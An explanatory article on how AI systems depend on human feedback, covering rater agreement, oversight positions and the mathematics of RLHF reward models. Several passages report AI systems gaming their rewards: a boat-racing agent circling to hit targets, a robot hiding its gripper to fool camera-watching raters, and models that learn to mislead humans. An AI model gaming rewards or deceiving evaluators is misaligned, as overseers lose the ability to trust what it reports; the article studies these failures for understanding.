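# Human-assisted AI: how AI systems depend on human feedback and supervision

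## What makes an AI system human-assisted

A human-assisted AI system is one whose training, tuning or live decisions depend on input from people. People give some of that input before anyone uses the system. For example, paid raters read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make similar answers more likely. People give other input while the system is running, as when a programmer approves a command for a coding program, or a person in an office answers a question sent by a driverless taxi. In both cases, a mistake in human judgment can affect what the system does.

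AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned without such input. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started from thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, beginning with random moves (Google DeepMind, 2017). People still built the program, chose the game and supplied the rules, but nobody had to say whether a move was good, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Under the definition used here, a system is human-assisted if somebody has to show it what to do, or judge or steer what it does. Engineers' design choices don't count, because they go into every AI system, and a term that applied to every system would be useless.

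Few systems are as pure as AlphaGo Zero. A good example of the middle ground comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which trained a language model named R1-Zero to reason through problems. Its rewards came from fixed rules, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024): a program checked whether the answer matched the known one or whether the code worked, and whether the output had the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and it mixed languages. So for the finished model, R1, the company collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a more conversational, human-aligned style, and later added a round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The rewards in that round came partly from a model of human preferences. R1 therefore depends on human judgment for its manners and much less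 for whether its sums are right. (Even R1-Zero started from a model that had learned from a mass of existing text, most of it in English and Chinese. People wrote text like that, though not in order to teach a machine.)

### Where people enter in training

The most direct way to teach a model is by demonstration, in which a person produces an example of the desired behaviour for the model to imitate. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

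The same trainers also ranked several replies to one message. A ranking is a set of comparisons, where a person chooses the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Ranking four replies, for example, amounts to six comparisons.

A rating scores one piece of behaviour without comparing it with another. In the *TAMER* experiments (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched a program play Tetris and sent it positive or negative signals in response to its moves. A correction changes the output instead of grading it. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that forecasts shipping costs from past data and a manager who corrects its mistakes.

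These inputs require different abilities from the person giving them. People can only demonstrate tasks they can do themselves, which rules out many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) gives the example of robots with many joints and a body unlike ours, where a human has no obvious way to show the right movement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model which learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Comparing results takes less skill, because the person only has to recognise the better one. But some skill is still needed, and a rater who can't tell which of two answers is right gives a comparison that looks just like any other.

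### Where people enter in operation

Once a system is in use, people answer its questions, approve its actions, or watch it and intervene. How much of this happens is largely up to the designer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the point by holding everything else fixed. They imagine one AI agent (a program that can act, for instance by browsing the web or running code) with one set of tools and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Then they vary the user's role:

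- An operator plans the work and does the searching, and the agent offers search terms or summaries.
- A collaborator edits a shared plan, splits the tasks with the agent, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
- A consultant answers the agent's questions, say about which areas of the literature to explore further, while the agent does the work.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example on the format of the final report.
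- An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and that's all.

The agent is equally capable in all five versions. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a limited one can run unsupervised on a narrow task. The idea that automation comes in degrees is much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most of today's AI agents are not fully autonomous.

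An AI system defers when it hands a decision to a person instead of making it alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a program that checks claims for welfare benefits. If an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income, the program should alert an official and, where necessary, hand over the case. The briefing also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on unless somebody has built in a mechanism for handing over.

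The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", which describe a person's position relative to a system, have spread from debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) gives the terms much the same meanings for automated processes in general. In practice, if the person does nothing, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead.

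A driver who supervises a partly automated car is on the loop. In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The EDPS uses this case to show that a car can meet conditions it can't interpret, and it stresses that human oversight helps only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that allows intervention. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that it hardly mattered. Being in the loop doesn't guarantee effective oversight either, since a person who approves everything adds little except delay. The diagram shows who could stop the system but not how likely they are to notice that they should.

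People also shift from one position to the other as they get used to a system. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, give it more autonomy than newcomers do, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* uses the term for any AI system that operates with human feedback or intervention, and Kaufmann and colleagues apply it to training, even when the learning program never pauses for human feedback. Natarajan and colleagues think it is more important to ask who makes the decision, which the label obscures. When a viewer flags an unsuitable video, the recommendation software considers the flag but still decides what to show next. When software warns a physician that oral steroids may be unwise for a diabetic patient,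 the physician decides, and would be treating the patient with or without the software. They call the second arrangement AI-in-the-loop. The distinction is useful but not sharp, since the decision is in effect automated if the physician accepts every suggestion because a computer made it.

### Rewards, written and learned

Much of the human input in training now works through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system has a policy, a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability. After each attempt, the system receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make actions with high rewards more probable.

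At each step *t*, the system receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward r<sub>t</sub>. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the observation is the prompt, the action is the response, and there is often just one reward at the end. This sum includes only the rewards, so if they leave out something the designers care about, training does not optimize for it.

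For a long time designers mostly wrote the reward by hand, and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) became the standard illustration of how that goes wrong. OpenAI was training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal well enough. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to catch them as they reappeared. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

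This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Adding points for progress could fix this particular game, but most tasks people care about are harder to put into a formula than a boat race. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings and nobody knows quite which function to use.

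A person watching the boat would have noticed the problem immediately, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have prevented the circling. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this idea to teaching a simulated one-legged robot to backflip, a movement that is easy to judge but hard to specify. The team spent two hours writing a reward by hand, based on backward roll, height and two other quantities, and it produced an inelegant flip. They also tried showing a person two short clips at a time and asking which was closer to a backflip. A second model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. This second model is called a reward model, its score is the learned reward, and the whole approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

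In 2008, Knox and Stone built TAMER, a system that learned to play Tetris from human ratings. Their 2009 paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describes two aims: avoiding large numbers of learning trials and letting people teach without programming expertise. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces numerical rewards with choices between behaviours. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied this approach to deep neural networks in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to text in work that included *Learning to summarize with human feedback* and later InstructGPT, a model trained to follow written instructions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, used the same methods as InstructGPT, with small changes in how data was collected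 from the trainers. The name RLHF became common only late in this period.

### Wanted, approved and scored

With a hand-written reward, we can compare what the designers want with what the reward scores. Learning the reward from people adds a third thing between them, which is what those people approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines all three as functions that take a prompt and an output and return a number.

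We *want* an answer to be correct, for example, but checking that usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. Developers can instead collect judgments of what people *approve*, typically from individuals in a hurry, who take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and are prone to accept an answer because it is assertive, long, or flattering. The learned reward *scores* outputs by automatically imitating those judgments, because asking a person about every output in training would be far too expensive.

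If all three are on the same scale, the total error of the learned reward splits into two parts:

scored − wanted = (scored − approved) + (approved − wanted)

The split matters because training puts pressure on both parts, and they fail in different ways. In the first kind of failure, the score no longer matches people's approval. The reward model was trained on a limited number of human choices, so the policy may find outputs that score highly but that people would dislike. Wen and colleagues cite a language model that was trained with a reward learned from users' votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and ended up writing long answers of lower quality. This kind of failure can be a nuisance or worse, but people who look at the outputs can see that they are bad and reject them. New human judgments of those outputs can also improve the reward model.

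Human review doesn't help when the reviewers mistakenly approve of behavior that isn't what they want. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and a person judged its attempts on video. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The reward model predicted approval well, so more comparisons from the same camera angle would have made it reproduce the evaluators' mistake more closely. OpenAI instead improved the evaluators' judgment by adding thick white lines to the scene to help them see depth.

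A program-checked reward, like the one for R1-Zero, replaces human approval with an automatic check. This avoids the errors of hurried raters, but, as in the boat race, the result depends on whether the check captures the goal. When a system is in use, there is usually no learned reward between a person's approval and the system's action. If a programmer approves a harmful command because it looks routine, the command runs even though its effect isn't what the programmer wanted.

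## Who gives the feedback and how consistent it is

A reward model learns to predict the approval of people who follow written instructions, usually for pay, and who often disagree with each other. Companies publish little about these raters. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls good data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT is still a good place to start because OpenAI described who the raters were, what they saw on screen and how often they agreed.

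### One judgment, from guidelines to dataset

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The screening test asked candidates to flag sensitive text, rank answers, write replies to delicate prompts, and say which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, though the final choice was subjective. The training data contained demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human ratings.

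Suppose one of these raters gets a request to summarize a news article about parrots, as in a screenshot that OpenAI published. The guidelines ask for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and tell raters in borderline cases to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Raters put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater following the instructions could therefore prefer a lively summary with an invented detail during training, and a dull but accurate one during the final evaluations.

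The rater sees one summary at a time, scores it from 1 to 7, and answers a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the summary gives harmful advice. The next page shows all the summaries together, and the rater ranks them from best to worst, with ties allowed. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Software then splits the ranking into pairs and drops any that are tied.

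Each remaining pair becomes a row with three entries: the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer. The reward model trains on these rows, which don't record why the rater preferred one answer or how strong the preference was.

### What each format gives and what it costs

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) sorts richer ways of asking for feedback by the form of the answer, and the table below follows its scheme.

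| Format | What the rater does | What the developer learns | Effort and weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | Which one won | Quick, but says nothing about how much better or why |
| Ranking | Orders several answers | Every pairwise result at once | Gets harder as the list grows |
| Rating scale | Gives one answer a score | How good it seems, even without a rival | Quick, but people use the same scale differently |
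| Rubric | Scores several qualities against written criteria | Which quality is lacking | Slower, and somebody has to write good criteria |
| Written critique | Explains what is wrong or right | Reasons, and a direction for improvement | Slow, and the model has to interpret the text |
| Edit | Rewrites part of the answer | A concrete better version | Slow, and the rater must be able to do the task |

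The survey also estimates how much scores and written reasons add to a simple choice, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several raters gave all three for each pair of answers. The choice alone held most of the information needed to recover the majority's preference, and scores and text added only a little. This is partly because each rater's choice is one of the votes that make up the majority. The written reasons were much more useful for predicting how strongly a rater preferred the winner. A simple choice is therefore enough for a developer who only wants to know which answer people prefer overall, but it is a poor way to find out where a chain of reasoning went wrong.

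Pairwise choices are popular in large part because they cost little to collect. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid ten professional designers about $90 an hour to compare AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics. Half of the designers each made about 1,900 comparisons in 13 hours, or about 24 seconds and 60 cents per comparison. Even at that rate, five opinions on one pair cost about $3, and a dataset may need hundreds of thousands of pairs. To save money, OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

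Developers also discard some of the detail in raters' feedback. Anthropic's early raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but Lambert notes that the company reduced these ratings to binary choices before training its reward model.

### How often raters agree, and what that allows

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons (±1.5 points), compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Agreement alone does not measure quality, because raters can agree by taking the same shortcut.

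It does limit how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose a share *p* of raters would prefer answer A to answer B. Two raters picked at random agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a fraction *p* of raters prefer one of two answers. A model predicting a single rater's choice can't do better than always naming the more popular answer, which will be right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger.

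If raters split in the same proportion on every pair in the dataset, 72.6% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16, and the best possible accuracy would be 84%. But the same agreement could also arise if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%. Predictions on the evenly divided pairs would be right only half the time, so the best possible accuracy would be 72.6%. Any other mixture would put the best possible accuracy between these two figures.

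InstructGPT's reward model predicted its own raters' choices 72.4% of the time. We can't tell from the agreement figure whether that is about as good as it could be or up to 11 points short. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from four-fifths of the raters and tested them on choices from the rest, accuracy fell to 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than individual raters' quirks, but the same company had selected and instructed all the raters.

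The ceiling also depends on whose judgment the model has to match. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters did so 77% of the time. The researchers themselves agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% when they had discussed the pair first. So a good part of the disagreement was error that more votes or more thought could remove. (Discussion can also make people give way to a confident colleague, so 95% may flatter the method.)

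Even professional designers often disagree. The rank correlations in *TASTE* imply that two designers agreed on only about 58% of pairs. In 47% of cases, a panel of five split three to two. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a model that always matched the panel's majority on the clearer cases and guessed on the three-to-two splits would match the majority 76.7% of the time overall. A single designer was in the majority 74.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would average 69%, because each member's own vote counts toward the majority. The designers agreed most on whether an image contained the text that the prompt asked for, and least on whether its colors went well together.

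Experts who share definite criteria are more consistent than lay raters. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts agreed fairly well on how much a reply soothed the user (0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less well on how much it endorsed the user's view (0.40). Agreement between pairs of lay raters ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. The gap is large, though its exact size is uncertain because the study used a different statistic for the lay raters.

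### Why raters disagree

How developers should handle disagreement among the people giving feedback depends on its cause. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, caused by things like inattention and unclear guidelines, from signal, where people answer differently because their beliefs and experiences differ. Developers should reduce the noise, but averaging away the signal discards real differences between people.

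If raters disagreed mainly because of careless mistakes, they would often contradict themselves too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested this by showing raters the same pair of answers again after a long delay, in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Agreement between different raters on the answers' overall similarity was much weaker, at 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though two raters were usually within a point of each other. The disagreement therefore seems to come more from steady differences between people than from carelessness. However, the raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better, so the result may not fully apply to judgments of quality.

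People can become less consistent as the work goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, a sign of labeling without much thought. The delay between students mattered more than their speed. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when more than a day separated them, while tweets labeled quickly caused no more disagreement than the others. Deadlines and exams spread out the work on the later batches, so it's hard to separate the effect of fatigue from that of scheduling.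 The timestamps also can't show whether students who worked at the same time talked to each other.

Raters' moods may also affect their feedback, though this is more speculative. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained stress may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. If 20% of judgments come from such raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Random errors average out as a developer adds raters, but this shift remains if the new raters work under the same conditions. Shared conditions also reduce how much information a group of raters provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much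 information as 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of the effect in real preference data is unknown.

The most direct evidence on preferences comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined two datasets with several raters per pair, and found that raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. They then read samples of these pairs to work out why. A pair could have more than one cause:

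- The answers differed in length or detail in 38% of the divided pairs in one dataset and 44% in the other. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53.
- The prompt was open to different readings in 20% and 22%. A user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer introduced itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt.
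- One or both answers contained errors in 14% and 24%, which raters could miss or weigh differently.

Some disagreements were more about values, such as whether to answer a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater error. The evidence points that way, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, not from the raters' explanations. If a rater clicked carelessly and the two answers happened to differ in length, the error would look like a preference.

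Better guidelines can reduce some of the disagreement among raters, for example by telling them how to treat an unclear prompt or how much length matters. When the guidelines settle a question of taste or values, though, raters agree more because they are applying the developer's choice instead of their own preferences. OpenAI's researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'.

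### What a vote leaves out

Suppose 100 people compare two answers about a cold remedy. Answer A is shorter, but answer B includes a warning for people with high blood pressure. The sixty healthy raters mildly prefer A, while the forty with high blood pressure strongly prefer B.

In a pairwise vote, 60 people choose A and 40 choose B. If the developer keeps all the votes, a well-fitted reward model will predict that A wins 60% of the time and give A a slightly higher score than B. If the developer takes the majority vote first, which is common practice, the dataset records a single win for A and omits the 40 votes for B. With only one rater per pair, the winner depends on who was assigned the task.

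If 60 people mildly prefer answer A and 40 strongly prefer answer B, A wins the vote, but B can still be the better answer on average. If a mild preference is worth 1 point and a strong one 3, A gets 60 × 1 = 60 points and B gets 40 × 3 = 120. B scores higher whenever the strong preference is more than one and a half times as intense as the mild one. Votes don't record how strong a preference is, so the count would be the same if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and 60 of them happened to pick A.

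Reward models trained in the usual way do badly on pairs of answers that raters disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested one that learned from averaged helpfulness scores on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on pairs where raters agreed, and still by 1.34 points on pairs where different raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every rater's judgment separately didn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and it was better at telling the pairs raters disagreed about from those they agreed on.

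Asking raters how strongly they feel helps too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on the strength of preferences made less confident predictions when the difference between answers was subtle. But people may use words like "strongly" and "slightly" differently. When the *TASTE* designers marked images for elements that didn't belong, the share each designer called major problems ranged from 3% to 26%. Adding up points across people, as in the cold remedy example, assumes that the points mean the same thing for everyone.

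Another approach weights raters by reliability, so that careful raters count for more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, describes models in which all raters share one underlying ranking of answers but differ in how closely they follow it. This makes sense if raters disagree because some make mistakes, but if they disagree because their values differ, the method will treat a consistent minority as unreliable and give less weight to people whose views are already losing. Liu and colleagues argue that deciding what to estimate is harder: an average preference, a subgroup's preference, or each person's own. More data won't answer that question. In the cold remedy example, the obvious solution is to give the warning to people with high blood pressure, but a single score for each answer can't represent that.

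### Who does the rating now

Nineteen of InstructGPT's contractors answered a voluntary survey. Three-quarters were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Almost all said the pay was fair, though they were answering their employer, and about half the team didn't reply.

In 2025 and 2026, feedback comes from general crowdworkers, paid specialists and ordinary users. Researchers still recruit crowdworkers on platforms such as Prolific. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labeling with AI suggestions, each worker labeled 20 quotations in about 35 minutes, with two hidden questions mixed in to check that they understood the task.

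AI companies mostly buy their data through vendors. According to Lambert, a typical small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch every week. Early batches often have quality problems, and the companies throw much of that data away. They have to book people with mathematics or programming skills weeks ahead. As models improve, human effort also goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what the models can do.

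The designers in *TASTE* earned $90 an hour, which is at the high end of this market. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize press reports of low take-home pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes of work and little support for people who see disturbing material. In some cases, vendors reportedly bill far more than they pay the workers. Most of these reports concern content moderation and safety labeling, so they may not apply to people who rank chatbot answers. The same vendors may move workers between these jobs, but public sources rarely show how often.

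Raters can also secretly hand the job to a chatbot, so a developer that paid for human opinions gets a model's without knowing it. The usual quality checks may not catch this. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 published labeling studies with language models. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, average agreement was 0.61 among humans and between 0.47 and 0.64 between humans and nearly all the models. On the other seven, it was 0.28 among humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between humans and those models. A rater who pastes in a model's answers would therefore look about as reliable as an honest one. If several raters used the same model, their agreement would probably rise, and the developer could mistake this for better quality.

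## How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. One answer gives the steps as a numbered list, another gives the same advice in a paragraph, and 73% of raters prefer the list. In RLHF, the reward model turns that vote into a gap between the two answers' scores, and reinforcement learning turns the gap into new probabilities of writing each answer. These probabilities often don't match the raters' 73–27 split. With fairly ordinary settings, a chatbot perfectly optimized on this vote would write the list 99.995% of the time.

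### The pipeline

Liu and colleagues describe the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT as the standard one.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate demonstrations | A pretrained language model and answers written by people | A model that tries to follow instructions |
| Sample outputs | That model and a new set of prompts | Several answers to each prompt |
| Collect choices | Those answers | Pairs with a winner and a loser |
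| Fit the reward model | The pairs | A model that gives any answer a score |
| Optimize the policy | Prompts without ratings, the reward model and the imitating model | A policy that scores higher |
| Repeat | Fresh answers from the new policy | New choices, then a new reward model and policy |

Imitation works like pretraining on a much smaller and better set of texts. Training makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in a demonstration more probable, given the text before it. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the demonstrations sixteen times over. After one pass it was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, but raters liked its answers better with more passes, so predicting what a trainer would write is evidently a different skill from writing answers raters like.

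Imitation has other limits. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* notes that imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking an odd synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones. The later steps are meant to correct these problems. They all start from the imitating model, so it is the base model in what follows.

The base model then answers new prompts several times each, and raters rank the answers. Ranking the model's own answers makes sense because the reward model will have to score answers of that kind. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, with each answer appearing in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt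 together solved the problem.

Repeating the cycle keeps the reward model accurate while the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues tested training without fresh comparisons by collecting them all at the start. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The early clips didn't cover the situations a better player gets into, so the reward model had captured only part of the goal. OpenAI repeated the cycle only in part for InstructGPT. Most of the comparisons used outputs from models that had learned by imitation, and some used outputs from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

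### From votes to scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model without its last layer. That layer normally produces probabilities for the next token, and its replacement produces a single number, the score. To connect scores with votes, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(r<sub>A</sub>) + exp(r<sub>B</sub>)) = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)

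Here r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two scores, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts a 73% majority, and a gap of 3 predicts a 95% majority. So the list should score about 1 point more than the paragraph. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. (A gap of 1 is worth about 174 Elo points.)

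The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the trainers' demonstrations averaged 0.

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize a loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r<sub>winner</sub> − r<sub>loser</sub>)

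The loss is small when the winner scores much higher than the loser, and large when it scores much lower. Suppose the reward model gives the list a 1-point lead. Each vote for the list then adds a loss of 0.31 and each vote for the paragraph adds 1.31, for an average of 0.58 over the 73–27 split. With no lead, the average would be 0.69. With a 3-point lead it would be 0.86, because each of the 27% of votes for the paragraph would add a much larger loss. The average loss is lowest at a lead of about 1, where the predicted split matches the real one.

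In practice, usually only one rater sees the coffee-stain pair. If the reward model were trained on that pair alone, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, however large it became. The gap stays near 1 because other raters chose the paragraph in many similar pairs. This only works if the reward model doesn't memorize individual pairs. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for just one pass over the data because further passes quickly overfitted it. As another safeguard, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the choice is. This caps the predicted majority at 95%.

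Reward models can be smaller than the policies they train. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for InstructGPT policies of up to 175 billion, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. Larger reward models are more accurate, up to a point. In the earlier work on summaries, doubling the reward model's size improved its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons improved it by about 1.1.

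### From scores to probabilities

If the policy were trained only to raise its score, it would end up giving the top-scoring answer to every prompt, even where the reward model is wrong. Developers therefore make it costly to move away from the base model. For each prompt, training aims to maximize

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the base model's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the base model would rarely give. The weight λ sets the price of moving. (Most papers call it β.)

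According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Keeping them close matters because too much optimization against a learned reward eventually makes the answers worse.

Suppose that the base model writes the list and the paragraph equally often, and that the list scores 1 and the paragraph scores 0. The table compares three policies.

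| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| List 73% of the time | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| List every time | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

At λ = 1, a policy that always writes the list scores worse than the base model, and one that writes it 73% of the time scores best of the three. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for moving away from the base model is so small that always writing the list scores best.

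There is an exact formula for the best policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Each answer's new probability is the base model's probability for that answer, multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and divided by Z, the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z

For any policy π, the quantity to maximize is the average of r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers. If we substitute the expression for r(y), the base model's probabilities cancel, and we are left with

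λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So the total is highest when π = π*.

With two answers, it's easiest to work with odds, because Z drops out:

new odds of A to B = old odds × exp((r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)/λ)

For the coffee stain, the old odds are even and the gap is 1. At λ = 1, the odds become e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the policy writes the list 73% of the time. This matches the split among the raters, because with even starting odds and λ = 1 the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. At λ = 0.1, the odds become e<sup>10</sup> to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy writes the list 99.995% of the time. InstructGPT's λ was 0.02, which would make the odds e<sup>50</sup> to 1. A smaller λ does make the policy favour the list more strongly, but no real training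 run gets near that figure, because a very rare answer hardly ever turns up in the samples, and then nothing pushes it down further.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the raters disagreed. If A is correct, B contains an error, and 27% of raters missed it, we want the chatbot to give A every time, and a small λ turns a noisy vote into reliable behavior. If the 27% just prefer paragraphs, the same small λ keeps giving them lists they don't want. The formula uses only the gap in scores, which is 1 in both cases.

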